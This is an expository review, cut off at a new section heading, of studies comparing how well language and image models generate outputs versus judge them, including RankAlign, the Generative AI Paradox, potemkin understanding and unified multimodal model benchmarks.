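Consistency checks usually ask a model a question and then ask it whether its answer is right, yes or no. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *RankAlign* that this tests only answers the model is confident enough to give, while a judge must also assess answers the model would hardly ever write. In Gemma-2-2B, a small base model from Google, the probabilities and the yes-or-no answers disagreed in both directions. The model's most likely next word after "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but it answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. It answered "Yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals, yet "mammal" after "A poodle is a kind of" ranked only 554th by probability among all the test examples.

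They therefore give every candidate answer two scores. The generator score is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the answer's first token after the question. The validator score is log(P("Yes") / P("No")) when the model is asked whether the answer is right. They call a model consistent if the two scores are highly correlated across all questions and candidates.

A model that has only learned to say "Yes" gets a perfect score on the usual check, which measures how often a model approves its own answers. The stricter measure, the correlation, can reveal this problem. An earlier training method raised the rate at which Gemma approved its own trivia answers from 81% to nearly 100%, but raised the correlation only from 0.19 to 0.20.

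The table gives Gemma's correlations before and after the training that Rodriguez and colleagues propose. The last two tasks contain only right answers.

| Task | All candidates, before | Right answers only, before | Right answers only, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a category (a bee is an insect) | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Finding a synonym in context | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Last word of a passage | – | 0.06 | 0.60 |
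| Trivia questions | – | 0.19 | 0.57 |

The correlation over all candidates is higher partly because both scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Among right answers alone it is much lower, but it isn't obvious that a good judge should do well on that measure. "Dog", "mammal" and "animal" are all correct for a poodle, and people write them with very different frequencies. An ideal judge would say "Yes" to all three with equal confidence, so its scores would not correlate with the generator's. Some of what Rodriguez and colleagues call a gap therefore comes from the judge rightly ignoring how natural an answer sounds. Before any extra training, Gemma's "Yes" scores ranked a right answer above a wrong one 97% of the time on the category task.

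The training method takes two question-and-answer pairs, checks which answer has the higher generator probability, and trains the model to give "Yes" a higher probability for that answer. It needs no labels for which answers are correct. The abstract reports that this closes the gap by 31.8% on average. The results section instead gives 31.8 as the average gain in correlation points, on a scale where 100 is perfect, which is a different quantity. All the models had only two or three billion parameters.

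Every candidate answer in the trivia test was right, but Gemma replied "Yes" to 64% of them before the training and 40% after. For the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, the share fell from 100% to 5%. The training compares "Yes" probabilities with each other but doesn't constrain their overall level, so the model's ranking came closer to its own probabilities even though most of its stated verdicts were wrong afterwards.

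Rodriguez and colleagues also tried the reverse, training the generator to follow the validator's ranking, but this worked less well. They conjecture that a model's generator scores come mostly from pretraining and are well calibrated, while its ability to judge depends more on post-training. This would fit the argument from the objective, but they did not test it.

### How good the implicit judge has to be

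In the version that allows for prompts, the theorem of Kalai and colleagues from the previous section reads

generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ.

Here V_c and E_c are the sets of valid and wrong replies to question c, and the maximum and minimum are taken over all questions. The judge's threshold becomes 1 / min|E_c|. The calibration term δ is the difference between how often the model's own replies exceed that threshold and how often replies in the training data do.

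For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the threshold is 1/364 and the fraction is 2/364, or 0.0055. Suppose that people in the training data always give the right date, and that the model has learned the birthdays of 80% of the people it is asked about. For the other 20%, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold, so the judge rejects them all, including the right one. Half of the test items are right dates, so the judge is wrong on half of the items about these people and on 10% of all items. Since δ is zero here, the theorem gives a generation error of at least 2 × 0.10 − 0.0055, or 19.5%, and the actual error is 19.9%.

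The proof links each kind of mistake by the judge to errors in generation. If the judge accepts a wrong date, the model gives that date more than 1/364 of its probability and will sometimes write it. If the judge rejects replies that are common in the training data, the model puts as much probability on rejected replies as the training data does, to within δ. Two valid replies below the threshold can hold at most 2/364 between them, so the rest of the probability on rejected replies must fall on wrong dates.

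Next-token training tends to make δ small. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the accepted replies as a group, scaling their probabilities up or down together would lower the loss, and training would make that correction. Reinforcement learning does not have this effect. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, in which the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely match its accuracy before reinforcement learning and match it less closely afterwards. The guarantee is therefore most secure for base models.

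So a base model that rarely generates errors must contain a good implicit judge. But a model with a good implicit judge can still make many errors. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.60 to someone's correct birthday, 0.30 to the date with day and month swapped, and spreads the remaining 0.10 over the other 363 dates. It will write a wrong date 40% of the time. The judge accepts the correct date and the swapped one and rejects all others, so it misclassifies only about one item in 700 when the errors are drawn at random. Kalai and colleagues describe generating valid text as harder, in this sense, than recognising it, which is the reverse of what the argument from the objective implies. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a forerunner of the theorem, likewise argues that a model that predicts text well can be expected to generate falsehoods even under ideal conditions.

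This comparison depends heavily on the errors being random. If a tester always used the swapped date as the wrong answer, the judge would accept every item and score 50%, no better than chance. A wrong answer built to differ only subtly from the right one is called a hard negative, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover a test made up of them. Comparing the two dates directly would still rank them correctly, at 0.60 against 0.30.

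The theorem also does not constrain the model's stated verdicts, so it is consistent with the imaginary model that preferred Paris by 60 to 1 but replied "Yes" when asked about Lyon.

A perfect model of error-free text would never generate an error, so it would arguably contain a perfect judge. Kalai and colleagues note that training such a model would take a prohibitive amount of data. Real text also contains errors, which a perfect model of it would reproduce.

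### The argument from the objective, with implicit verdicts allowed

The strongest of the three readings is that the loss contains no signal for verdicts. Once implicit verdicts count, this reading fails in far more cases than it did for written verdicts. Every update that raises the probability of "Canberra" relative to the alternatives trains a ranking, even if nobody in the text judges an answer. The reading that written verdicts are too scarce also fails. Implicit verdicts come from the same probabilities the model uses to write, so it can't learn to produce good answers reliably while those probabilities favour bad ones.

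The ranking is still only by how likely a text is, so a popular myth will outrank an unpopular truth.

Only the weakest reading fits the evidence, namely that nothing in the loss makes a model's stated verdicts agree with its probabilities. A kappa of 0.25 and the low correlations in *RankAlign* are about what one would expect if this were true, although neither study shows that the training objective is the cause. But this reading implies only that the verdicts and probabilities will differ, not which will be more accurate. In the models with at least 70 billion parameters that Song and colleagues studied, the stated verdicts were more accurate.

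## What the generative AI paradox hypothesis claims

The argument from the objective compares a model's writing with its own judging. The generative AI paradox hypothesis compares models with people. West and colleagues, in *The Generative AI Paradox*, first released in October 2023 and presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024, state it as

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε.

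Here t is a task, such as summarising news articles. The generation score g measures how well a person or model produces the output, for instance as the share of summaries that raters accept. The understanding score u measures how well the person or model does on a test about that kind of output. The arrow means "if … then", and ε is the threshold for the gap in understanding scores. The formula means that if a person and a model are equally good at producing something, the person's understanding score will be higher by more than ε. West and colleagues want ε to be "reasonably large" but don't give a number.

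Suppose ε is 10 points, and raters accept 80% of a person's summaries and 80% of a model's. The person and the model then each try to pick the accurate summary of an article from four candidates. If the person is right 95% of the time and the model 70%, the gap is 25 points and the hypothesis holds for this task. If the model is instead right 90% of the time, the gap is only 5 points and the hypothesis fails, although the person is still the better judge.

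A model's generation score rarely matches people's exactly, so a claim about what follows if the scores match would usually be trivially true. West and colleagues therefore test a slightly different claim, that models "meet or exceed" people at generation while lagging behind them at picking the right answer. They assume that people who improved enough to match the model's writing would judge even better than they already do, which is plausible but needs its own evidence. When the model writes worse than people do, the test has no bearing on the hypothesis.

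### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The formula makes a relative claim, that models understand less than people who generate equally well. An absolute claim would be that a model scores lower at judging than at generating, which would make its generation–verification gap (the judging score minus the generating score) negative. An independence claim would be that a model's ability to generate doesn't depend on its ability to understand.

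The abstract of *The Generative AI Paradox* makes it easy to confuse the independence claim with the absolute one. It describes generative capabilities as "not contingent upon" understanding, which is the independence claim, and adds that they "can therefore exceed" it, which raises the possibility of the absolute claim. Later writers have emphasized different parts. *The Future of Facts* (2026), a study of how models state and verify facts, cites the paper for cases where generation seems to outpace verification. Ananya's *Science News* article, *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, reports the finding as independence.

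The relative and absolute claims can come apart in both directions, as these invented scores show (again with ε at 10 points).

| Task | g, person and model | u, person | u, model | Relative claim | Absolute claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing summaries | 80 | 95 | 70 | Holds | Holds |
| Solving riddles | 50 | 95 | 75 | Holds | Fails |
| Writing jokes | 80 | 65 | 65 | Fails | Holds |

The model is 20 points worse than the person at recognising the right answer to a riddle, but it still recognises right answers more often than it comes up with them. Both the model and the person are better at writing jokes than at judging them, so that gap is not specific to the model.

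The results of West and colleagues' image experiments resemble those in the riddles row. The models were less accurate than people at picking the right image, but their picks were more accurate than the generated images. One system drew the images and others judged them, so the two scores don't describe a single model. *GENIUS* (2026), a set of tests for image generators, likewise found that some models often correctly answered questions about what a prompt called for but then failed to draw it.

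Testing the relative claim requires giving the same understanding test to people and models with similar generation scores. Generation and understanding scores needn't share a scale, since the formula only compares g with g and u with u. But people and models must be tested under the same conditions. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study in which people beat language models at verb agreement in nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When another researcher gave models a few worked examples, the models did as well as people or better.

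The absolute claim can be tested without comparing models to people, but the scores for producing and judging must be comparable, and chance levels make this difficult. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Even when a model had defined a concept correctly, it misclassified about 28% of examples and failed on 40% of the examples it had to write itself. On these raw figures, the models judged better than they produced. But random guessing would misclassify only 50% of examples, so Mancoridis and colleagues double the classification figure to give 55%, which makes judging look worse than producing.

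Independence is much harder to establish, because average scores are almost no help. Suppose a model writes the right answer to 80 of 100 questions and picks the right candidate answer for 80. It will do both on about 64 questions if the two abilities are unrelated, and on 80 if it can write only answers it can also recognise. The two scores are the same either way. Even a large overlap might only mean that some questions are easy in every format.

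West and colleagues found that, across tasks, people's judging scores rose more steeply with their generation scores than GPT-4's did. This is consistent with the model's generation not depending on understanding, but also with its writing depending on understanding in some tasks and on memorised phrases in others.

Better evidence would come from disabling part of what a model understands and checking whether its output changes. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes such an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a pregnant patient's symptoms and asked which other symptom to check for, the model suggested visual disturbances. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of preeclampsia, the likely diagnosis, its top suggestion became decreased appetite, a sign of a different illness. This is only one prompt, and representing a diagnosis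 is not the same as judging an answer. Still, the result counts against a sweeping claim that output is independent of understanding, because the model's suggestion depended on its representation of the diagnosis.

### Selective and interrogative evaluation

West and colleagues measure understanding in two ways. In selective evaluation, the model picks the right output from several candidates, as in the summary example. The score depends heavily on how hard the wrong candidates are to reject. A summary of a different article is easy to reject, but one that gets only a name or date wrong is much harder.

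In interrogative evaluation, the model answers questions about an output it has generated. West and colleagues give the example of a story by GPT-4 about three friends who build a house. The story mentions years of "sketching designs", but GPT-4 then answered that the friends had sketched only one. The main language experiments used multiple-choice questions. For example, a model might write an article to fit a given summary, then choose the summary that best fits its article. These experiments included questions only about outputs that people had checked and found correct.

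Human performance in the interrogative comparison is partly assumed. West and colleagues had people answer questions about the models' outputs, but didn't have them write their own. The researchers assumed that people would be nearly perfect on simple questions about work they had produced themselves.

Selective evaluation always requires the model to make a judgement. Interrogative evaluation does so only for some questions, such as whether a reply suits the conversation before it. A question about how many designs the friends in a story sketched tests reading comprehension, and a model could get it wrong and still be a decent judge of stories. As West and colleagues applied them to language models, both methods also rely on what the model says or chooses when asked, so they miss any judgement implicit in its probabilities.

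### What a test score says about understanding

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that passing a test made for people proves little about whether a model understands a concept. A concept such as "haiku" divides texts into valid and invalid examples, and people misunderstand it in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A small set of questions can therefore detect all the usual human misunderstandings, and Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set that does this a keystone. A model might misunderstand the concept in a way that no person does, answer every keystone question correctly, and still fail on other questions.

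Their best-known example is a rhyme. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft", and when asked, it correctly said that the two words don't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, an illusion of understanding created by answers that no human interpretation of the concept could explain. (It is also a case where the judging was right and the production wrong.)

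Queloz and Beckmann object that GPT-4o must have some understanding behind the façade, since it could explain the scheme and detect the error. On their "polyphonic" account, a model's output comes from many mechanisms of uneven quality that combine, compete and sometimes override each other. The abilities to do a task, explain it and spot mistakes in it usually go together in people, but they may depend on separate mechanisms in a model. For example, when asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of carrying the one, but it had used one pathway to estimate a sum near 92 and another to work out that the last digit was 5.

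A failed test therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the ability. The relevant mechanism may be inactive, misapplied or outweighed by less reliable ones, or the model may be unable to do enough computation before it has to answer. In one study that Queloz and Beckmann cite, amplifying the reliable mechanisms that language models already had raised their accuracy at balancing parentheses from about zero to nearly 100%. A model can also pass a test without having the ability. Another model classified film reviews reliably, but it did so partly by the actors' names, and swapping a name often reversed its classification.

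Queloz and Beckmann propose looking inside the model instead. They say a model understands what it is doing in a given case when its output comes from "sound circuitry", meaning internal structure that tracks the relevant parts of the subject well enough to be reliable, is activated correctly in that case, and controls the output. The standard is demanding, and they concede that the largest models are too complex to reverse-engineer in full.

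Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that no one needs to look inside a model to tell whether it understands. They start from the observation that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them, which they consider better evidence than any theory of mind or diagram of a network. They also argue that mechanistic findings don't by themselves show that an internal state represents anything. They agree with Queloz and Beckmann that poor performance doesn't prove a lack of understanding, and compare models to children, who give plenty of bizarre answers.

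Researchers can still test the formula despite this dispute, because u is only a score. The dispute affects the inference from a low u to "the model doesn't understand". If Queloz and Beckmann are right, a model with a low u may already have what it needs to judge well, and post-training or more time to reason could help it do so. Mancoridis and colleagues' argument raises a different problem. If models misunderstand things in unfamiliar ways, the same u may mean different things for a person and a model, so even a model that matched people on the test might understand less than they do.

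### The assumption about people

The paradox depends on a contrast with humans. West and colleagues, citing research on expertise, say that people nearly always have a basic understanding before they can produce expert work. Nouha Dziri, a co-author, makes a stronger claim in Ananya's article, where she calls understanding "a prerequisite" for people to generate correct text.

West and colleagues assume that humans would score near-perfectly on interrogative evaluation, but that may be too high for scientists whose knowledge is only tacit. Queloz and Beckmann cite recent work arguing that a scientist's understanding of a phenomenon is often an unspoken model, which becomes properly scientific understanding only once it turns into an explanation that colleagues can follow. Such a scientist could plausibly produce good work and then do badly in an oral exam about it. However, a tacit model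 is still a kind of understanding, and the experiments asked simple questions about what a text contained. The example is a better objection to the claim that people can explain whatever they can produce, which is a stronger claim than the hypothesis requires.

### Explanations besides the training objective

West and colleagues suggest two reasons, besides the next-token objective, why models might generate better than they understand. One is that models are trained on text by many authors. Such a model may sacrifice details to get a document's style and overall shape right, and the answers to questions about a document often depend on its details. The story about the house fits this description. West and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable prompt can push a model towards imitating a particular individual. If the explanation is right, asking a model to write and judge as the same careful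 author should narrow the gap, but they did not test this.

Models also train on far more text than a person could read. West and colleagues estimate that an average reader would need more than 32 years to get through Wikipedia alone. A model may have already seen a solution that a person would have to work out, and can reuse it without the same reasoning. If so, models should lose much of their advantage at generation when a problem is unlike anything in the training data.

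West and colleagues also suggest that developers may have kept the architectures and training methods that favour generation, because people find generation hard and a machine that does it well is valuable. They compare this with the way popular architectures seem to suit languages like English, which have received the most attention from researchers. On this view, the next-token loss need not be the cause, since developers who had selected for good judges might have ended up with a different balance between generation and judgement from the same loss. The gap between the two should then shrink as automated judging becomes more valuable. A smaller gap in newer models would be only weak evidence for this explanation, because West and colleagues also expected the paradox to be less pronounced in stronger models.

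## Experiments that compare models with people

Between July and September 2023, West and colleagues tested the hypothesis on two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on several systems that draw or interpret images. The language experiments used 13 existing datasets: five on commonsense reasoning, three on dialogue, two on reading comprehension, two on whether one statement supports another, and one on summarising news. They tested each model on 500 examples per dataset, with no worked examples in the prompt. Both models are long out of date, so their scores matter mainly as the evidence behind the hypothesis.

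### Writing an answer and choosing one

Each dataset was used for two tests. In one, the model wrote a response and three crowdworkers voted on whether it was acceptable. In the other, a selective evaluation, the model chose from a list of candidates and scored only if it picked the dataset's reference answer. Crowdworkers also took the selective test, but did not write responses. The human writing score came from crowdworkers' ratings of the reference answers, which people had originally written.

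In one item, Austin had a rough day at work, went to a bar and had a drink, and the question is why he did this. GPT-4 wrote that he probably wanted to relax, unwind or escape his stress for a while. It then had to choose among "Settle down", "Go to the bar" and "Order a drink", and it picked "Go to the bar" instead of the reference answer, "Settle down".

On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models scored higher than people at writing answers and lower at choosing them. Both models did so on seven of those 10. When crowdworkers compared answers side by side, they often preferred GPT-4's answer to the reference, usually because it was longer, more informative or more elegant.

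The human writing score is the weakest part of this result. "Settle down" counts as human writing, but someone wrote it as an option in a multiple-choice test, and a person answering freely would probably say more. By West and colleagues' classification, 11 of the 13 datasets started out as tests of choosing. Real human writing scores could therefore be higher than the reported ones, and the hypothesis applies only where a model writes at least as well as people. But if the crowdworkers write worse than whoever wrote the reference answers, the case for the hypothesis is stronger, because even weaker writers beat the models at choosing. Nobody tested the same people on both writing and choosing, so the data can't show whether the reported writing scores are too low or too high.

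The human choosing score is probably too generous. Three crowdworkers answered each item, and the majority answer counted. If each of them were right 85% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be right 94% of the time. The hypothesis is about a person rather than a panel of three. The models had no such help, and the published sampling settings worked slightly against them: a model that gave the right option a probability of 0.8 would still pick another one a fifth of the time. (The preprint of *The Generative AI Paradox* lists a different setting, which would have prevented this.)

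The count of ten also does not reflect the size of the differences. Crowdworkers accepted most of the answers from both people and models, so the two writing scores could not differ by much. With 500 examples, a three-point difference between two scores near 90% could easily be due to chance. West and colleagues do not state how large a difference had to be to count.

A model's writing score also isn't directly comparable to its choosing score. A written answer passes if raters find it acceptable, and GPT-4 could offer three motives for Austin at once, while a chosen answer has to match the single reference. The scores therefore can't show whether GPT-4 writes better than it judges in absolute terms.

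The results also do not isolate the effect of next-token prediction, because OpenAI had post-trained both models, and that training could easily have taught them to write the kind of answer that crowdworkers like.

### When the wrong answers are nearly right

West and colleagues varied how hard it was to choose the right candidate on the two datasets that came without wrong ones. The task in XSUM is to write a summary of a news article, and the task in FaithDial is to write a reply that sticks to the facts in a short passage. Each item had one right candidate and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%.

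The wrong candidates in the easy version came from other articles or passages. GPT-4 wrote the hard negatives in response to an altered source, in which up to two entities, such as names, had been replaced with others of the same type from the same document. The resulting response reads like a competent summary but might, for example, credit the wrong politician with a speech.

GPT-4 chose the right XSUM summary 100% of the time in the easy version and 19% of the time in the hard one. Crowdworkers remained accurate in both. GPT-4 did much worse on hard XSUM items than on hard FaithDial ones, and West and colleagues link this difference to the length of the texts.

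A score of 19% is worse than guessing. If the test had the usual 500 items, guessing would produce a score that low only about once in a thousand attempts, so something must have steered GPT-4 away from the right summary. Style is the most likely explanation, since GPT-4 had written all three wrong candidates and a person had written the right one. The crowdworkers had also often preferred GPT-4's prose. A better test would have had GPT-4 rewrite the correct summary so that all four candidates shared a style, but West and colleagues report no such control.

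If GPT-4 chose the wrong summaries because it prefers its own style, it still judged them badly. A good judge rejects a summary that names the wrong person, however well it reads, and the crowdworkers did so. But we can't tell from the score whether GPT-4 misses the errors or detects some of them and still picks the smoother text.

The same 19% may also have affected another of the paper's findings, that people's choosing scores rise more steeply with their writing scores than GPT-4's do. That comparison uses the hard version of XSUM and has only one point per dataset, so a single outlier can change the slope a lot.

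### Questions about a model's own text

For the interrogative evaluation, West and colleagues used three of the datasets in reverse, having the model write a passage and then answer a question about it. With XSUM, the model wrote an article, then tried to pick the best summary of it. With Mutual+, a dialogue dataset, it wrote the conversation leading up to a given reply, then tried to pick that reply. With HellaSwag, a commonsense dataset, it wrote the lead-in to a given sentence, then tried to pick that sentence. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made frequent mistakes, and crowdworkers who read the same passages were consistently more accurate, even though they hadn't written them.

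This measured human score is for readers, but West and colleagues assumed a near-perfect score for authors. Their assumption seems safe for simple questions about short passages, but less safe for long passages, where authors do forget or contradict what they wrote.

West and colleagues also printed a few GPT-4 stories, with simple questions they chose because the model got them wrong. Some of the errors are debatable. In a story about hidden treasure, Sara "constantly discouraged" her friends' dangerous adventures. When asked whether she had discouraged this one, GPT-4 said yes, and the paper marks that as an error because the story doesn't say so explicitly. The paper also counts one answer as an error because it contradicts what GPT-4 had just said, even though it calls the answer itself correct. These examples are illustrations and don't count towards the scores.

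The results differed when the task was to obey a strict rule. In one example, GPT-4 had to write a sentence of ten words in which the third was "soft", the seventh "beach" and the tenth "math", and then say whether its sentence met the rule. On 13 kinds of rule, with 50 examples of each, it was often better at checking than at writing. West and colleagues suggest that precise rules are easy to check but hard to follow when writing. A habit of replying "no" could account for some of the advantage, so the paper also reports accuracy separately for correct and incorrect outputs. The absolute claim therefore did not hold for every kind of writing, even in 2023.

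### Students and two algorithms

A small experiment used people who had studied the subject. In *Does GPT Really Get It?*, Reid and Vempala (2024) gave computer science students and three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) the same kinds of questions about two algorithms. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers, and the Ford–Fulkerson algorithm finds the most that can flow through a network of pipes or cables.

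In five increasingly difficult questions, respondents had to solve a trivial case, solve a longer one, write code, explain the algorithm or construct an example, and finally reason about a modified version. Reid and Vempala analysed responses from the 23 of 34 students who completed at least half the survey and said they understood the algorithm.

All three models were nearly perfect at writing code but did worse at working through the longer case. The students were better at working through the case than at writing code. This resembles the paradox, and the paper describes the students as better at "evaluating", but there the word means running the algorithm on particular numbers, not judging whether someone's answer is right. Reid and Vempala suspect that the models wrote code so well because code for famous algorithms is common in their training data.

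If the later questions count as tests of understanding, the results for the relative claim are mixed. GPT-4 wrote better code than the 13 undergraduates, but it also beat them on the last two questions, which goes against the hypothesis. The 10 doctoral students scored about as well as GPT-4 overall and significantly better on the hardest question, which fits the hypothesis. The groups are small, and Reid and Vempala warn that the students may have been tired, so they decline to conclude that GPT-4 understands the algorithms better than undergraduates do.

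One question did ask for something close to a verdict. It stated, correctly, that the greatest common divisor (GCD) of three numbers a, b and c equals the GCD of GCD(a, b) and GCD(b, c). The models often tried to disprove this. GPT-3.5 offered the numbers 8, 12 and 6, for which both sides equal 2, and declared the statement false. GPT-4 and GPT-4o correctly judged that their counterexamples didn't work, but they kept offering new ones and failed to produce a good answer. Some of their replies ended in nonsense. No student did anything similar.

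Another task was to give a network in which Ford–Fulkerson would find exactly six flows before stopping. Six of the nine students who got this question drew six parallel routes, which solves it without calculation, and the other three skipped it. None of the models gave a network that needed six. The students were better than the models at producing an answer to this question, and Reid and Vempala argue that the models lacked a shortcut that anyone who can picture the network will find.

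### One system draws and another judges

For images, West and colleagues used different systems to generate and to evaluate. Midjourney generated the pictures. CLIP and OpenCLIP, two families of models that score how well a picture matches a caption, chose between two pictures, so guessing would score 50%. In an easy pair, the wrong picture was a good image of something else. In a hard pair, it was one of Midjourney's failed attempts at the same caption.

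The table gives percentage scores for the version of OpenCLIP that West and colleagues chose as the best. COCO captions describe everyday scenes, and the requests in the other three sets are more unusual.

| Captions | Midjourney, drawing | People, all pairs | OpenCLIP, all pairs | People, hard pairs | OpenCLIP, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 85.0 | 92.9 | 81.7 | 85.7 | 63.5 |
| PaintSkill | 80.4 | 99.3 | 85.3 | 98.6 | 70.8 |
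| T2ICompBench | 71.2 | 97.0 | 84.5 | 94.0 | 69.0 |
| DrawBench | 62.6 | 100 | 84.5 | 100 | 69.0 |

People judged better than OpenCLIP throughout, and the difference was largest on hard pairs. West and colleagues report that OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from 100% on easy pairs to about 69% on hard ones. Some of the samples are small. DrawBench, for example, had only 42 hard pairs, and OpenCLIP got 29 of them right.

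West and colleagues didn't ask people to draw, but assumed that an average person couldn't match Midjourney's style. They concluded that image systems are better than people at generating but worse at judging. However, the raters judged only whether each picture matched its caption, and a crude pencil sketch of three fire hydrants matches "a photo of 3 fire hydrants" at least in the number of hydrants. People might well beat Midjourney's 63 to 85% on that measure, and then the hypothesis wouldn't apply.

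The scoring was also generous to Midjourney, which draws four pictures for each prompt and was counted as successful if the best one was right. If the four attempts were independent, a success rate of 85% per prompt would need only 38% of the individual pictures to be right. Someone has to find the good picture, so the drawing score depends partly on human judgement.

Across all pairs, OpenCLIP's judging score is higher than Midjourney's drawing score in three of the four rows, so the absolute claim fails for these systems. On hard pairs alone, however, the drawing score is higher in three of the four rows. The scores for all pairs are simple averages of the hard and easy halves, and nearly every system was perfect on the easy half, so West and colleagues could have produced either result by changing the proportion of easy pairs.

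None of this bears directly on next-token prediction. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, not to generate anything, so it learns to evaluate from the start. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025) note in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* that models of this type are often insensitive to word order and struggle with counting and spatial relations. Models can therefore fail on hard negatives without having been trained to generate.

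In the interrogative test, other systems answered 1,871 questions about Midjourney's pictures, such as whether a picture contained a certain object. BLIP-2 is a model built to interpret images, and BingChat and Bard were general chatbots from Microsoft and Google. The scores are again percentages.

| | COCO | PaintSkill | DrawBench | Parti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney, drawing | 84.0 | 52.0 | 72.0 | 84.0 |
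| People | 95.9 | 97.7 | 96.3 | 96.8 |
| BLIP-2 | 91.2 | 88.6 | 85.3 | 90.6 |
| BingChat | 80.5 | 87.2 | 80.7 | 87.2 |
| Bard | 74.0 | 66.3 | 56.3 | 59.4 |

People again did best. The more advanced chatbots mostly did worse than BLIP-2, which surprised West and colleagues. When one system was shown Midjourney's drawing of a blue pizza and asked whether it was a pizza, it answered no and explained what a pizza normally looks like. The two chatbots sometimes refused to discuss pictures with people in them, and their scores exclude those questions.

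BLIP-2 beat Midjourney's drawing score on all four sets, but the tasks aren't equally hard. A drawing must match every detail in the caption, while each question concerns only one. If a caption has five details and a system gets each right 90% of the time, independently, it will draw only 59% of captions correctly but answer 90% of the questions correctly.

### One model that draws and judges

The published version of the hypothesis explicitly allows the generator and the judge to be separate systems. Jeong and colleagues object that this makes it hard to assess how the two abilities are related, so they used the same model to generate and to judge. They tested three versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of open image generators.

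Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, trained to predict the random noise added to a picture, given the picture's caption. To get an implicit verdict from it, Jeong and colleagues add noise to a finished picture, have the model predict that noise once with each candidate caption, and choose the caption that gives the smallest error.

Each version drew 2,212 pictures from simple prompts, and a picture counted as correct only if all three annotators approved it. The oldest version got 717 right (32%) and the newest got 1,529 right (69%). The model then had to match its own correct pictures to their captions. For example, it had to pick "a parking meter left of a teddy bear" over the same caption with "right of", "above" or "below".

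The versions that drew better also judged better, with a correlation of 0.77 between drawing accuracy and judging accuracy. The models matched captions more accurately to the pictures they had drawn correctly than to the full set, which included the failures, so they weren't simply recovering the prompt that produced each picture. These results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that generating is independent of understanding. Still, some of the correlation may arise because certain prompts, such as those with a single object, are easy both to draw and to judge. Some of the judging scores are also based on very few pictures, since the oldest version drew only six correct pictures in 400 attempts at spatial relations.

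The newest version's accuracy on colours and spatial relations fell by 33 to 40% when the pictures came from the other two versions. Across ten existing benchmarks, it averaged 39%, while earlier versions that are much worse at drawing averaged 43%. On its own, that result would look like strong evidence for the paradox, since the best generator would seem to be the worst judge.

Much of the problem was in the standard scoring method, which missed a lot of the model's existing ability to judge. The prediction error depends on how much noise the testers add, and at some noise levels the newest version's errors gave almost no information about the caption. Jeong and colleagues used 5% of each dataset to learn how much weight to give each noise level. With those weights, the newest version overtook the older ones, and its score on one test of matching attributes to objects rose from 63% to 98%.

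More recent work tests unified models, which can answer in either words or pictures. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, wrote 646 questions that a model can answer both ways. For example, one task is to name the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude* and also draw him. In another, the model sees three ducks and two birds and has to swap the numbers, in words or in a new picture. GPT-5-mini marked the answers and agreed with human annotators on 92% of a sample of 200.

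The results cover eleven systems and four kinds of question. Answers in words were more accurate than answers in pictures in 40 of the 44 combinations of system and question type. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, for example, got 95% of the world-knowledge questions right in words and 63% in pictures. On reasoning, it scored 61% in words and 31% in pictures. Three of the four exceptions involved following instructions to edit a picture, where an open model called Bagel scored 76% in pictures and 59% in words.

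*UniCorn* (2026) also concludes that unified models understand images better than they draw them, which is the opposite of the claim that models can produce but not evaluate. It compares these models to patients with conduction aphasia, who understand speech but can't repeat it accurately, and proposes using a model's better understanding as a signal for training its drawing.

These tests don't refute the relative claim, because Wang and colleagues didn't compare the models with people. People would presumably also find it easier to name García Márquez than to draw him. The tests of understanding also mostly measure production in another medium, since the models answer in words rather than judge a picture.

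Wang and colleagues' training experiments are more informative about whether a model's words and pictures draw on separate knowledge. The researchers taught models new facts, or changed old ones, using only words or only pictures, and then tested both. Training on one often had little effect on the other, and outdated facts tended to persist. If the words and pictures drew on the same knowledge, correcting it should have changed both.

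This separation may result largely from how developers build unified models. *What Generation Knows* (2026) explains that interpreting a picture relies on its overall meaning, while drawing one requires fine visual detail, so many designs use a separate encoder for each task. Language models have no such division, so the results for pictures may not apply to them.

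## Comparing production and judgement within one model

The absolute claim is that a model judges worse than it produces, regardless of how people compare. This matters in practice because many methods for improving a model's answers have it write several and keep the one it rates highest, which helps only if it can identify the best one. The claim is awkward to test because the probability of succeeding by random guessing usually differs between producing and judging.

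### Choosing among a model's own answers

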